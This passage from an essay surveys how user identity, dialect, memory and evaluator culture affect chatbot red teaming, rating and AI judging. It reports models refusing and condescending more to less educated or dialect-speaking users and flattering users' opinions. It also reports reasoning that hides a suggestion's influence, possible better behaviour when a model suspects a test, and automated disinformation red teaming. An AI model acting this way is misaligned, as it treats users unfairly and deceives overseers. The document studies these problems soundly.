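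The participants also described benefits. Most were willing to take part again, and 14 of the 20 wanted more than 45 minutes. They said they had learned how easily a chatbot adopts a user's prejudices, and many felt they were protecting other people from regional universities. These accounts may be somewhat too positive, because the researchers who heard them had just explained why red teaming was valuable. But the participants' willingness to continue a painful task is some sign that they found it worthwhile.

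Kim, Lim and colleagues recommend better screening, more explanation of how chatbots produce prejudiced text, and credit for finding good answers as well as bad ones. They had a counselling psychologist watch for distress and paid participants in full even if they stopped early. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that red teamers need to be able to disengage and get mental health support. Having a psychologist at every session would be expensive for a company that runs such tests every week.

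Dividing up the work could reduce the burden on red teamers from the affected group more cheaply. STAR found that insiders were not clearly better at making a model fail, at least when the prejudice was widely known. For such prejudices, members of the group could choose the topics and judge a sample of the answers, while other people spent the hours in between trying to provoke the model. This would spare members from having to invent insults about themselves, though they would still have to read some.

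## Do AI models answer differently according to who seems to be asking?

Two red teamers could ask the same question and report the answers honestly, yet send the developer different reports because the model answered them differently. In a typed conversation, the model can draw on a tester's language, dialect and name, what she says about her country or education, and anything it has saved from earlier conversations.

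A model may change its answers for different reasons than a person in a survey interview, who might be embarrassed. It may have learned from its training text to associate a way of writing with a kind of person, or learned from raters which answers please which users. Developers also build in some differences deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits for users the company believes are under 18, and more cautious refusals for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A red teamer who spends a week asking about explosives from an ordinary account might be flagged, and so find the model safer than most people do.

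Models are much easier to experiment on than people. A woman who has already answered a survey will remember it when a second interviewer arrives, but a researcher can send a model the same message in two fresh conversations and change only the user's name. The same model responds both times, so there is no composition effect to rule out. A model can still answer the same message differently by chance, so the researcher has to repeat each version many times. Red-team conversations often run well beyond one message, and long conversations are hard to replay because a different first answer might lead the user to write something else next. For this reason, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compared only the answers to a user's first message.

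### Dialect

In sociolinguistics, the matched-guise technique tests what people infer from the way someone speaks. Listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They showed 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and tweets in standard American English. They then asked the models about the people who had written the tweets, without mentioning race.

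In one test, the only evidence in a hypothetical criminal trial was a tweet. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence, they chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Hofmann and colleagues found broadly the same results whether the tweets in the two dialects were translations of each other or unrelated, which suggests that the gap didn't come mainly from differences in content.

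The models reacted quite differently when race was mentioned explicitly. GPT-3.5's associations with African Americans were much more favourable than those of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback (1.05 against −0.22, on a scale from −2 to 2). But GPT-3.5's associations with the dialect were about as negative as GPT-3's (−1.03 against −1.15). A red teamer who tested GPT-3.5 for racism by mentioning race could have found none, while one who pasted in a relative's tweets in the dialect would have found negative associations.

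These old models were judging the writer of a text, not replying to a user. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested the replies of two small models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. They gave the models 2,219 prompts from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he gave no biography but made the request in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

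The model refused more often when a user said he was Black. When he wrote in dialect instead, it almost never refused, and its answers were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text but also more negative, especially about politics and religion. The same man could therefore find the model overcautious or too blunt, depending on whether he stated his background or just wrote the way he talks.

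It is uncertain how far this applies to real speakers. Haq and Saldías used one wording for each dialect. They refined the wordings with a language model and checked them against linguistic guidelines, but didn't have native speakers write them. The African American version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the plain version didn't ask for help. The request for help or the chatty tone may explain some of the drop in refusals.

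Other experiments present a model with both dialects at once. They probably overstate the bias a single tester would see, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the comparison itself makes the bias larger.

### Education, English and country

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some testing common misconceptions and the rest taken from science exams. The biographies differed in the user's education, command of English and country. The table shows how often each model failed to choose an answer.

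| Model | No biography | Less educated, non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Of the three models, only Claude refused more often. It told one user that a question seemed to be outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. GPT-4's slight drop on the science questions could have been due to chance.

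Country mattered less than education. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about equally well for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Claude did worse for the Iranians, but better for the Chinese users and American men than for users with no biography. This doesn't look like an effect of cultural match, which wouldn't explain why a model from an American company also did better for Chinese users.

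A single tester would struggle to notice even Claude's threefold increase in refusals. If she asked 20 questions each way, she could expect about two refusals with the village biography and about one without it. She would need to ask roughly 190 questions each way to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

The biographies probably exaggerate the problem, because a language model wrote most of them and, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, these models tend to caricature people. Few users write a paragraph about themselves before asking a question. Nobody seems to have published results from repeating the experiment on current flagship models, so it isn't clear whether they still do this.

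### Names

A name is a more realistic cue, because some chatbots store it. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI took real requests to ChatGPT and had six of the company's models answer them for users with different first names. The names were typical of men or women, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. GPT-4o then compared the answers. The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality by the gender or race a name suggested.

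They also looked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising John to become a doctor and Mary to become a nurse. Since such differences can arise by chance, they subtracted the cases that reversed the stereotype. If 3 pairs of answers in 1,000 fitted a stereotype and 2 reversed it, the net rate would be 1 in 1,000. For gender, the measured net rate was below 1 in 1,000 in ordinary English-language chats. It was higher when users asked for a story, averaging over 2% for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the other models. Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced the models' biases, which were 3 to 12 times larger before that stage of training.

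The results on race are less reliable than those on gender. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated closely with people's (0.86), but the correlation was only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* also notes that the study used mainly English conversations and common American names. The study therefore provides little evidence of how the models would treat someone named Nguyen in Hanoi or Otieno in Nairobi.

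OpenAI now runs a harder test of this kind, with more than 600 requests that had often led GPT-4o mini to give stereotyped answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives scores of 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant, where lower is better. The differences are within the margin of error, so they show no sign of progress across the three versions. The scores can't show whether the effect has shrunk since 2024, because the requests and the scale are different. They also cover only male and female names. Because OpenAI chose the requests based on an older model's answers, the test may miss stereotypes specific to newer models.

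### Language and local custom

Language is the hardest cue to change by itself. A question in Khmer suggests that the user is Cambodian, but the model may also find it harder to understand, and its safety training may work less well in Khmer. Most of the accepted findings in Singapore's first exercise came from regional languages, but that doesn't show that the models were reacting to the testers' nationality.

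*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* describes a way to separate the effect of a user's stated country from that of the language they use. The researchers added a sentence such as "I am from India" to a request, then sent it to GPT-5.4 and two other models in English and in a language of that country. If the answers are about the same, the models are responding mainly to the stated country. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which makes the experiment easy to repeat but can mislead. If the probability of one of two answers is 51% for Indians and 49% for Americans, this small difference will look like a complete reversal.

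An English-speaking tester can't solve the problem by asking the model to act as a native speaker of another language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared personal advice generated in 12 languages with advice from a model told it was a native speaker of each language. The advice differed, and the size of the difference depended on how the instruction was worded.

Users want some adaptation. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, answered orange. When the question mentioned Japan, the model answered green, the usual colour there. It could give the local answer, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to get it. A Japanese tester might report "orange" as a failure, while an American tester would probably see nothing wrong with it.

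Models can also adapt for no good reason. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) gives an example in which Gemini 3.1 had to describe the quantity of eggs in a picture of a basket. It usually answered "some". It answered "half" for a user called Lucas who had mentioned samba, but still answered "some" when the user's Brazilian background was stated outright. With Chinese cues, the pattern was reversed. It's hard to see how a Brazilian custom would explain this, and a single example could easily be chance.

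Developers need a rule for telling welcome adaptation from unfair treatment. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instructs graders to compare a model's answer with the one it gives after researchers have removed every sign of the user's identity. Graders count differences in substance and ignore tone, wording, length and level of detail. Under this rule, a model can greet some users more warmly as long as it gives them the same diagnosis. The rule also seems right for dialect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found that models could recognise features of the dialect but overwhelmingly replied in mainstream English. Some users may find that cold, and others would dislike a chatbot that imitated them, but the choice of dialect doesn't change what they learn.

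Ignoring length and detail is riskier, because the missing detail may be a warning. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a saved style preference was enough to make a model omit safety information from later answers to unrelated questions. A developer would do better to count any missing fact that could change what the user does.

### What the chatbot remembers

Saved preferences are a particular problem for red teamers who use their own accounts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) notes that ChatGPT may save details about users without being asked, as it did when one user mentioned liking work-life balance. Two testers could therefore send identical messages and get different answers because of what they wrote in earlier chats.

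A chatbot's answers can also depend on where it stores a detail about the user. Eloundou and colleagues compared names saved in ChatGPT's memory with names in custom instructions, the text in which users describe themselves. With GPT-4o mini, harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the name was in memory.

A test of how a model's memory of its user affects its answers needs to look at individual answers as well as the average. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models questions about other people's emotions, with and without a stored user profile, and recorded how often the profile flipped an answer. If a profile corrects five answers in a hundred and makes five others wrong, the model's accuracy stays the same even though ten answers have changed.

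Testing from a blank account makes reports comparable, but many users have accounts with saved memories. Red teams could ask each question twice, once with no memories and once with a realistic set. The instructions for using memories should also stay the same across tests. *PersistBench* (2026) includes one set of instructions that tells a model to ignore memories unless it needs them, and another that tells it to personalise every response.

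### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with users or tells them what they want to hear. Training on human preferences may encourage this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people preferred and trusted models that validated them, so raters may reward flattery without meaning to.

The user's wording usually gives the model some evidence of her opinions. A tester who writes "Surely this joke is harmless?" invites a different answer from one who writes "Is this joke racist?", and people from different places may phrase such questions differently. But a model could also guess the user's opinions from her background. That would be a problem for red teaming, because the person best able to recognise an insult to her group might be the person the model is least likely to insult. Similarly, white Americans expressed more support for integration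 to Black interviewers than to white ones. I know of no experiment that has tested this with red teamers.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that bias fell by about 30% in OpenAI's own test of 500 prompts. The test covered political bias in general, so it doesn't show how much less often GPT-5 agrees with the user. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes moral questions in which the user suggests an answer. GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that the suggestion had influenced it. GPT-5.6 Sol more often reasoned about the question itself without mentioning the suggestion, which made the suggestion's influence harder to detect. To find out whether a suggestion changed the answer, testers should ask again without it rather than rely on the model's reasoning.

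### Could a clumsy disguise give the tester away?

Models sometimes reason about how someone will grade or monitor them, and may then behave better than usual. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol very rarely did this in simulated everyday use, but did it more often in some artificial tests, especially impossible coding tasks.

An unnatural cultural cue might make a model suspect a test and behave better than usual. Real users seldom state their race and job before asking for one sentence about anarchism, and few people type "wif" for "with". An outsider imitating a dialect might therefore see better behaviour than a native speaker would. This is conjecture, and the drop in refusals that Haq and Saldías found doesn't support it, although their two small models may be worse at spotting tests than the largest models. Researchers could check by having native speakers and outsiders write the same requests,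 then counting how often the model's reasoning mentions a test.

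## Can AI interviewers, judges and red teamers remove the effect?

Developers now use language models for much of the work of raters and red teamers, including interviewing people about a chatbot, judging its answers and trying to make it misbehave. These models have no nationality, so people may have less reason to be polite to them, and they have no client to please when they report a failure. But an AI interviewer still speaks a particular language and may have an accent and a face, and what an AI judge counts as harmful depends on whose data it was trained on.

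### Do people tell a machine more?

An AI voice interviewer uses one program to turn the respondent's speech into text, a language model to decide what to say next, and a speech synthesiser to say it. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues reviewed these systems in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) and concluded that they can already run ordinary surveys, including one with 123 questions. Three of the four authors work for VKL Research, which has built such an interviewer.

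Their review gives some reason to expect people to be candid with AI interviewers. In one study, most respondents felt at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a person, particularly on sensitive topics. In another, people disclosed more to a chattier survey bot but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers. Making an AI interviewer more humanlike may therefore bring back some of the politeness that using AI was meant to remove.

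Speech recognition can also be less accurate for some respondents than for others. The best systems get about 5% of English words wrong, or about 11% in real time, and heavy accents can make this worse. Transcription also removes the tone of voice. If a tester hesitates and then says that an answer is "fine", the language model receives only the word "fine", while an interviewer from her own country might have asked what was wrong.

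AI interviewers seem to be more consistent than people. In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), AI agents interviewed job applicants more uniformly than human recruiters did, and those interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. Chicago Booth, the business school, reports that applicants complained of gender discrimination half as often after an AI interview. The experiment was very large, but *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that it covered only one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

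An AI interviewer can be consistent and still bias the answers. The quirks of 20 human interviewers partly cancel out, but if one AI conducts every interview, its quirks affect every answer. Suppose AI interviewers differ from each other as much as human ones often do, with an intra-interviewer correlation ρ of 0.02. By the design-effect formula, 1,000 interviews by a single AI would then be worth 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.02), or about 48 independent ones. Researchers couldn't detect this from the data, because there would be no second interviewer to compare.

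An AI interview may also change what people think. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at The Ohio State University, 2025) reports that people gave an AI more detailed answers about politics than in a traditional survey, but that explaining their reasons seemed to polarise their views slightly.

### Lukewarm comments and glowing ratings

In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an AI interviewer to ask people about AI. American workers on Mechanical Turk chatted for 10 to 15 minutes with one of six models, without being told which. CLUE, a system that runs on GPT-4o, then read each conversation and interviewed the worker about it. The researchers had 1,206 sessions after filtering out poor data.

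At the end, CLUE asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.58. Another program scored people's general comments as bad (1), mediocre (2) or good (3), and the average was 1.97. If both scales ran from 0 to 100, the ratings would average about 90 and the comments about 49.

Workers needed a 99% approval record to take part, so they may have thought a high rating was the safe choice. The scoring could also explain some of the gap, since a bland comment like "it was okay" from someone who was quite satisfied might be scored as a 2. Either way, a developer that collected only the ratings would have missed most of the criticism. CLUE had no human interviewer for comparison and only American respondents, so it can't show whether people were franker with the AI interviewer, or whether that depends on culture.

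### Does a face or an accent bring matching back?

Tirumala and colleagues note that researchers could choose an AI's voice to suit each respondent, but that nobody had yet tested this. The closest experiment since then seems to be *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), which varied the AI's face instead. In that study, 215 Black and white people in Britain, Germany and the United States each had a mock job interview of about three minutes with a realistic AI avatar. The avatar shared the participant's race, gender, both or neither, and all participants were told afterwards that they had been rejected.

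Matching made no difference to how much people trusted the avatar before the rejection. Afterwards, people whose avatar was of another race were more inclined to think their ethnicity had affected their treatment (2.19 against 1.82 on a five-point scale, p = 0.027). People also rated the outcome as less fair if they shared only race or only gender with the avatar (about 2.6) than if they shared both or neither (about 2.9). This second result could easily be chance, because Lau and colleagues tested many outcomes and there is no obvious reason why sharing one trait would be worse than sharing none.

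The experiment doesn't show whether people would hide criticism from such an avatar, because the researchers measured what participants thought of the interviewer, not how candid participants were. All the avatars had the same American voice, so the effect of accent remains untested. For now, a developer that wants to avoid matching effects has good reason to use plain text.

### AI judges in other languages

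An AI judge reads a chatbot's answer and decides whether it is harmful. A group of government AI safety institutes, from countries including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, has compared such judges with human experts. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the group translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The AI judges differed materially from the experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

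Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but that people who knew the languages found errors in them. Similar totals can hide a real difference. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers are harmful in English and 28% in Telugu, and that the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers in both languages. If it catches 80% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, it will flag

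- in English, 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%
- in Telugu, 0.6 × 28% + 0.1 × 72% = 24%

The chatbot would appear equally safe in both languages. These numbers are invented, but only someone who reads Telugu could discover the problem.

The same institutes later tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that AI judges in that exercise often disagreed with human annotators and could not reliably replace them.

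How often an AI judge agrees with people can depend more on the subject than on the language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), people checked a sample of GPT-4o's safety labels. On a scale where 0 means chance, agreement varied less by language (0.69 in Hindi, 0.67 in Bengali and 0.65 in Marathi) than by type of prompt (0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for gender and caste discrimination, and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts). In *BabelSafe* (2026), people in 13 language settings agreed with a model's labels for 88.1% of simple requests but only 72.6% of chatbots' answers, which are what a judge mostly has to assess.

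Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six AI judges the same answers in English and in five translations. The judges were least consistent about whether an answer was culturally sensitive. On requests about violence and crime, Gemma 3's verdicts on this question matched 77% of the time, but it gave one verdict so often that the agreement was hardly better than chance (0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance). Google Translate may have caused some of the inconsistency by losing cultural details.

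Translating answers into English first doesn't produce a neutral verdict either. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o judged answers in their original language and in English translation, and the two verdicts matched 72.4% to 90.1% of the time. In every language tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did.

Differences between AI judges can be larger than those between groups of people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets, using 12 reasonable versions of the task. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Averaged over the versions, it was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for the older GPT-4o mini. This 21-point gap is more than twice the nine-point gap between in-group and out-group raters in STAR, although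 the material was different. Models gave nearly the same labels when rerun on the same version, so a developer that only repeated its test would have trusted the result.

### Can a model answer as a member of a group?

Instead of hiring Black raters, a developer could tell a model to rate a comment as a Black person would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this on 23 freely available models, using real ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They compared the whole spread of ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. For one comment, four men gave offensiveness ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale, and four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. The measure Occhipinti and colleagues used is

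similarity = 1 − (average number of steps needed to turn one set of ratings into the other) / 4

Turning the men's ratings into the women's takes one step on average, so the similarity is 0.75.

Without any instruction about identity, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Similarly, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that on most of its datasets, models' judgements were least like those of young men from Sub-Saharan Africa and most like those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The Community Alignment project found that chatbots' own answers express a narrow range of values, so it isn't surprising that their judgements do too.

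Telling chat-tuned models to answer as a Black person made their ratings less similar to Black raters' ratings. Similarity fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. For a Black woman's profile, it fell by 0.087. The table shows how much each group's average offensiveness rating differed from the overall average, and how much the profile changed the models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

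| Profile | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models overstated the difference for Black raters by about half and produced one for women where none existed. Occhipinti and colleagues call this a stereotype, which seems fair. For politeness, the models shifted in the wrong direction for Asian raters.

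Before developers trained these same models to follow instructions, giving them a profile brought them closer to every group, which suggests that the training made profiles less effective. Larger models were no easier to steer, but the study didn't include the leading commercial ones. It also had only about six human ratings per text, so it gives only a rough estimate of what each group thinks of a given text.

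Telling the model more about the rater doesn't solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of up to nine facts about a rater on five models. When the task was to spot toxic comments, one to three facts helped four of the models, but the full profile was never best. The best combination raised Mistral's agreement with people from 0.276 to 0.323. That gain is probably overstated, because eight facts allow 255 combinations and the best one will look good partly by luck. For politeness, adding the rater's race cut Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

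Saakyan and colleagues tested predictions for cultures instead of American demographic groups. They trained two models on real ratings and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict whether most people from a culture would call a text unsafe. On the D3CODE ratings, none of the four consistently beat a program that always answered "unsafe".

### Red teaming from local fact-checks

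An automated red teamer can send thousands of requests without getting tired or upset, but somebody has to decide what it asks about. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) took their topics from 9,815 fact-checking articles by local journalists, in English and Hindi from India and in English and Spanish from the United States. A program grouped the false claims in these articles into 501 recurring stories. GPT-4o listed the people, places and events in each story and how they were connected, then used each list to write a request for a misleading social media post. The table shows how often four chatbots complied.

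| Chatbot | US, English | US, Spanish | India, English | India, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 55% | 86% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 18% | 36% | 39% |

These models are old, and GPT-4o helped select clearly harmful requests, so the rates are weak evidence of how current chatbots behave. The comparison between places is more useful. English didn't always have the lowest compliance rate, since both Llama models complied less often in Spanish. The two OpenAI models complied about equally often everywhere.

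But the chatbots refused different things in each country. The American refusals often concerned foreign wars or possible libel, while the Indian ones mostly concerned religious and ethnic conflict or prominent politicians. The five people who appeared most often in the American stories were all different from the five in the Indian stories, but the lists for two languages in the same country overlapped a lot. So country seems to matter more than language for disinformation.

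Anecdoctoring still relied on local people at several points. Fact-checkers had found the false claims, and a researcher who knew the language and the place reviewed every request. Four researchers checked 200 results. Agreement between the AI judge and the two reviewers was 0.96 for the United States but 0.65 for India, because one Indian reviewer was much more reluctant to call a result a clear violation. The other agreed with the judge every time, so a developer that hired only one of them would have judged the AI differently depending on which one it hired.

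The method also depends on published fact-checks. Cuevas and colleagues say that these exist for more than 70 countries, but they don't cover stereotypes such as a story that gives the drug user a Malay name. The researchers didn't compare the program with human red teamers either, so we don't know what local testers would have found that it missed.

### Which steps still need people?

On this evidence, programs can take over the repetitive parts of testing, such as rewording and repeating requests. People from the affected culture still have to choose the topics or local sources and say what their community finds offensive, because models that imitate them tend to produce caricatures.

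They are also needed to check the AI judge in each language. They should see some of the answers it passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise they can't find the harm it missed. This doesn't have to be expensive. If a reviewer checks 200 randomly chosen answers and agrees with the judge on 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. A second reviewer from the same place would show how much the result depends on one person's threshold for harm.

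The case for using people from the respondent's own culture is weaker for interviews, because nobody has shown whether they or text-based AI interviewers get more honest criticism of a chatbot.

Automation doesn't remove the reporting effect altogether, because the people who choose the topics and check the labels still report to the developer.

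## How can a study separate the effect of matching from everything else?

To find out whether cultural match changes preference data, researchers could hire raters in Kenya and the United States and randomly assign each one to work for a Kenyan or an American evaluator. All the raters would judge the same AI answers in English, with the same instructions. Pay and the rules for rejecting work could differ between the two countries, but within each country they would be the same for both evaluators.

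The evaluators could be real project leaders who plan to use the ratings, so nobody has to lie to the raters. Each would introduce herself with her name and city and sign the weekly feedback, which is a stronger cue than a name on a consent form. At the end, the researchers should ask the raters where they think the evaluator was from. If only 40% know, and the evaluator's country changed the overall result by 4 percentage points, the effect among those who noticed was about 4 / 0.4 = 10 points, assuming it was zero for the rest.

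Raters should sign up before they learn who the evaluator is. In the survey experiment *Investigator Racial Diversity and Clinical Trial Participation*, Black respondents who saw a photo of a Black investigator were 12.6% more interested in joining a clinical study than those who saw a White investigator. If raters reacted this way to an invitation, each evaluator would attract different people. Some raters may still leave after reading the introduction, so the researchers need to count dropouts for each evaluator.

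Researchers also have to decide who counts as Kenyan. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence to current residence, because a recent immigrant may not have adopted local values yet. They trust nationality less, since people with two passports may report whichever one gets them better-paid work.

### What should the raters judge?

Suppose each rater sees 60 pairs of answers, chooses the better answer in each pair and marks any faults.

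- In 10 pairs, one answer contains an error that anyone could look up.
- In 10, one contains a mistake that Kenyans are more likely to notice, such as putting the city of Kisumu on the Indian Ocean.
- In 10, one contains a mistake that Americans are more likely to notice, such as putting their Thanksgiving in October.
- In 10, both answers are sound but one is much more cautious, as a rater might think a company would like.
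- The other 20 are ordinary pairs without planted faults.

The sound answers test for false alarms. If Kenyan raters mark more of the planted faults for a Kenyan evaluator but no more of the sound answers, their reports have become more accurate. They may be franker or working harder, so the researchers should also compare how long the raters took with each evaluator. If the raters mark more of both, they may just have become stricter.

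The pairs that offer a choice between a more and a less cautious response matter most for RLHF, because the reward model would learn a preference for caution. These pairs have no correct answer, so if raters chose differently with different evaluators, the difference wouldn't show which choice was sincere. The researchers could compare these choices with one the rater makes for herself, such as which of two chatbots she would like to use free for a month.

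A few pairs should appear twice, to measure how often the same rater changes their mind. This check adds little work but is rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting one.

### Which comparison shows what?

In the invented example from the start, Kenyan raters marked 60% of answers as offensive when the evaluator was Kenyan and 50% when the evaluator was American. American raters marked 30% with the Kenyan evaluator and 40% with the American one.

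| Effect | Comparison | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Kenyan raters' average minus American raters' average | 55 − 35 = 20 |
| Reporting, Kenyan raters | Kenyan evaluator minus American evaluator | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Reporting, American raters | Kenyan evaluator minus American evaluator | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Matching | Half the difference between the two reporting effects | (10 − (−10)) / 2 = 10 |

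If both reporting effects were 10 instead, the matching effect would be zero.

A coin toss assigns the evaluators, so differences between the raters can't explain the reporting effects. But a study can't randomly assign culture, so the composition effect might come from culture or from something else that differs between the two groups, such as how badly they need the money. The same is true of any difference in how strongly the two groups react to an evaluator. Adding evaluators from a third country, such as Japan, would help show whether Kenyan raters respond to foreigners in general or to Americans in particular.

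### Writing the comparisons as one model

A mixed model estimates all of this at once. It combines effects that apply to whole groups with terms for individual people and items:

rating = β₀ + β₁R + β₂E + β₃(R × E) + rater + evaluator + item + error

R is ½ for a Kenyan rater and −½ for an American one, and E is the same for evaluators.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average of the four cells | 45 |
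| β₁ | Composition effect | 20 |
| β₂ | Average effect of having a Kenyan evaluator instead of an American one | 0 |
| β₃ | Interaction, which is twice the matching effect | 20 |

For Kenyan raters with a Kenyan evaluator, the model gives 45 + 20 × ½ + 0 × ½ + 20 × ¼ = 60, as it should.

The rater term accounts for some people being strict about everything. Maurer and colleagues describe such terms as each person's baseline. The evaluator term captures any effect an evaluator has on all her raters, such as making them feel at ease. The item term accounts for some answers being more offensive than others, and the error is whatever remains. Without the rater and evaluator terms, the analysis would treat 60 judgements by one woman as if they came from 60 women.

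Researchers could test β₃ by fitting the model with and without it, as Saakyan and colleagues did for cultural zone, and checking whether including it improves the fit by more than chance would.

When the outcome is a choice between two answers, the left side of the formula becomes the log odds of choosing one of them. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) fitted a simple model of this kind to the votes of seven people who each compared 20 pairs of stories. The model had a term for each pair, because some pairs had a clearer winner, and one for each person, because some people tended to prefer stories by reasoning models.

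Whether an interaction appears can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or log odds. Suppose a Kenyan evaluator raises one group's figure from 50% to 60% and the other's from 90% to 93%. The first group reacted much more in percentage points, but the two reacted almost equally in log odds, since the odds rose by about half in both. Researchers should report the results on both scales and choose the main one before they see the data.

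The model above also assumes that matching has the same effect on every item, which seems unlikely. A Kenyan respondent might say more to a Kenyan evaluator about an answer on Kisumu, but not about an arithmetic error. Researchers can let the effect vary from item to item by including what statisticians call a random slope, but this requires many items as well as many raters. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* warns that when the set of items is fixed, the chance of detecting a real effect typically stays below 100% however many people take part.

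### Why is one evaluator per country not enough?

A study with one Kenyan evaluator and one American can't separate the effect of culture from the other differences between those two people. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that the real sample size in such a study is one, however many participants it has. They suggest naming the experimenters in the write-up, because a researcher who has to write that people reacted more to Albert than to Trixie will be slower to conclude that people react more to men.

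Their best example comes from research on child witnesses. Some studies found that jurors believed children less than adults and others found the opposite, but most had used only one or two witnesses of each age. Wells and two colleagues then used 42 witnesses, 14 in each of three age groups. Witnesses of the same age differed so much that a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier results had mostly depended on which children and adults each study happened to use.

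The same problem limits the usability experiment at Virginia Tech, where Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones had one Indian interviewer and one American. The design effect shows how serious it is. Suppose that k evaluators from each country each work with m Kenyan raters. If σ is the standard deviation of the raters' scores and ρ is the intra-interviewer correlation, the average score for one country's evaluators has variance

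(σ² / km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = σ²[ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)]

The difference between the two countries' evaluators has twice that variance:

2σ²[ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)]

Adding raters per evaluator shrinks only the term that contains m, so the standard error of the difference cannot fall below σ√(2ρ/k). With ρ = 0.05, this minimum is about 0.32σ with one evaluator per country and 0.10σ with ten.

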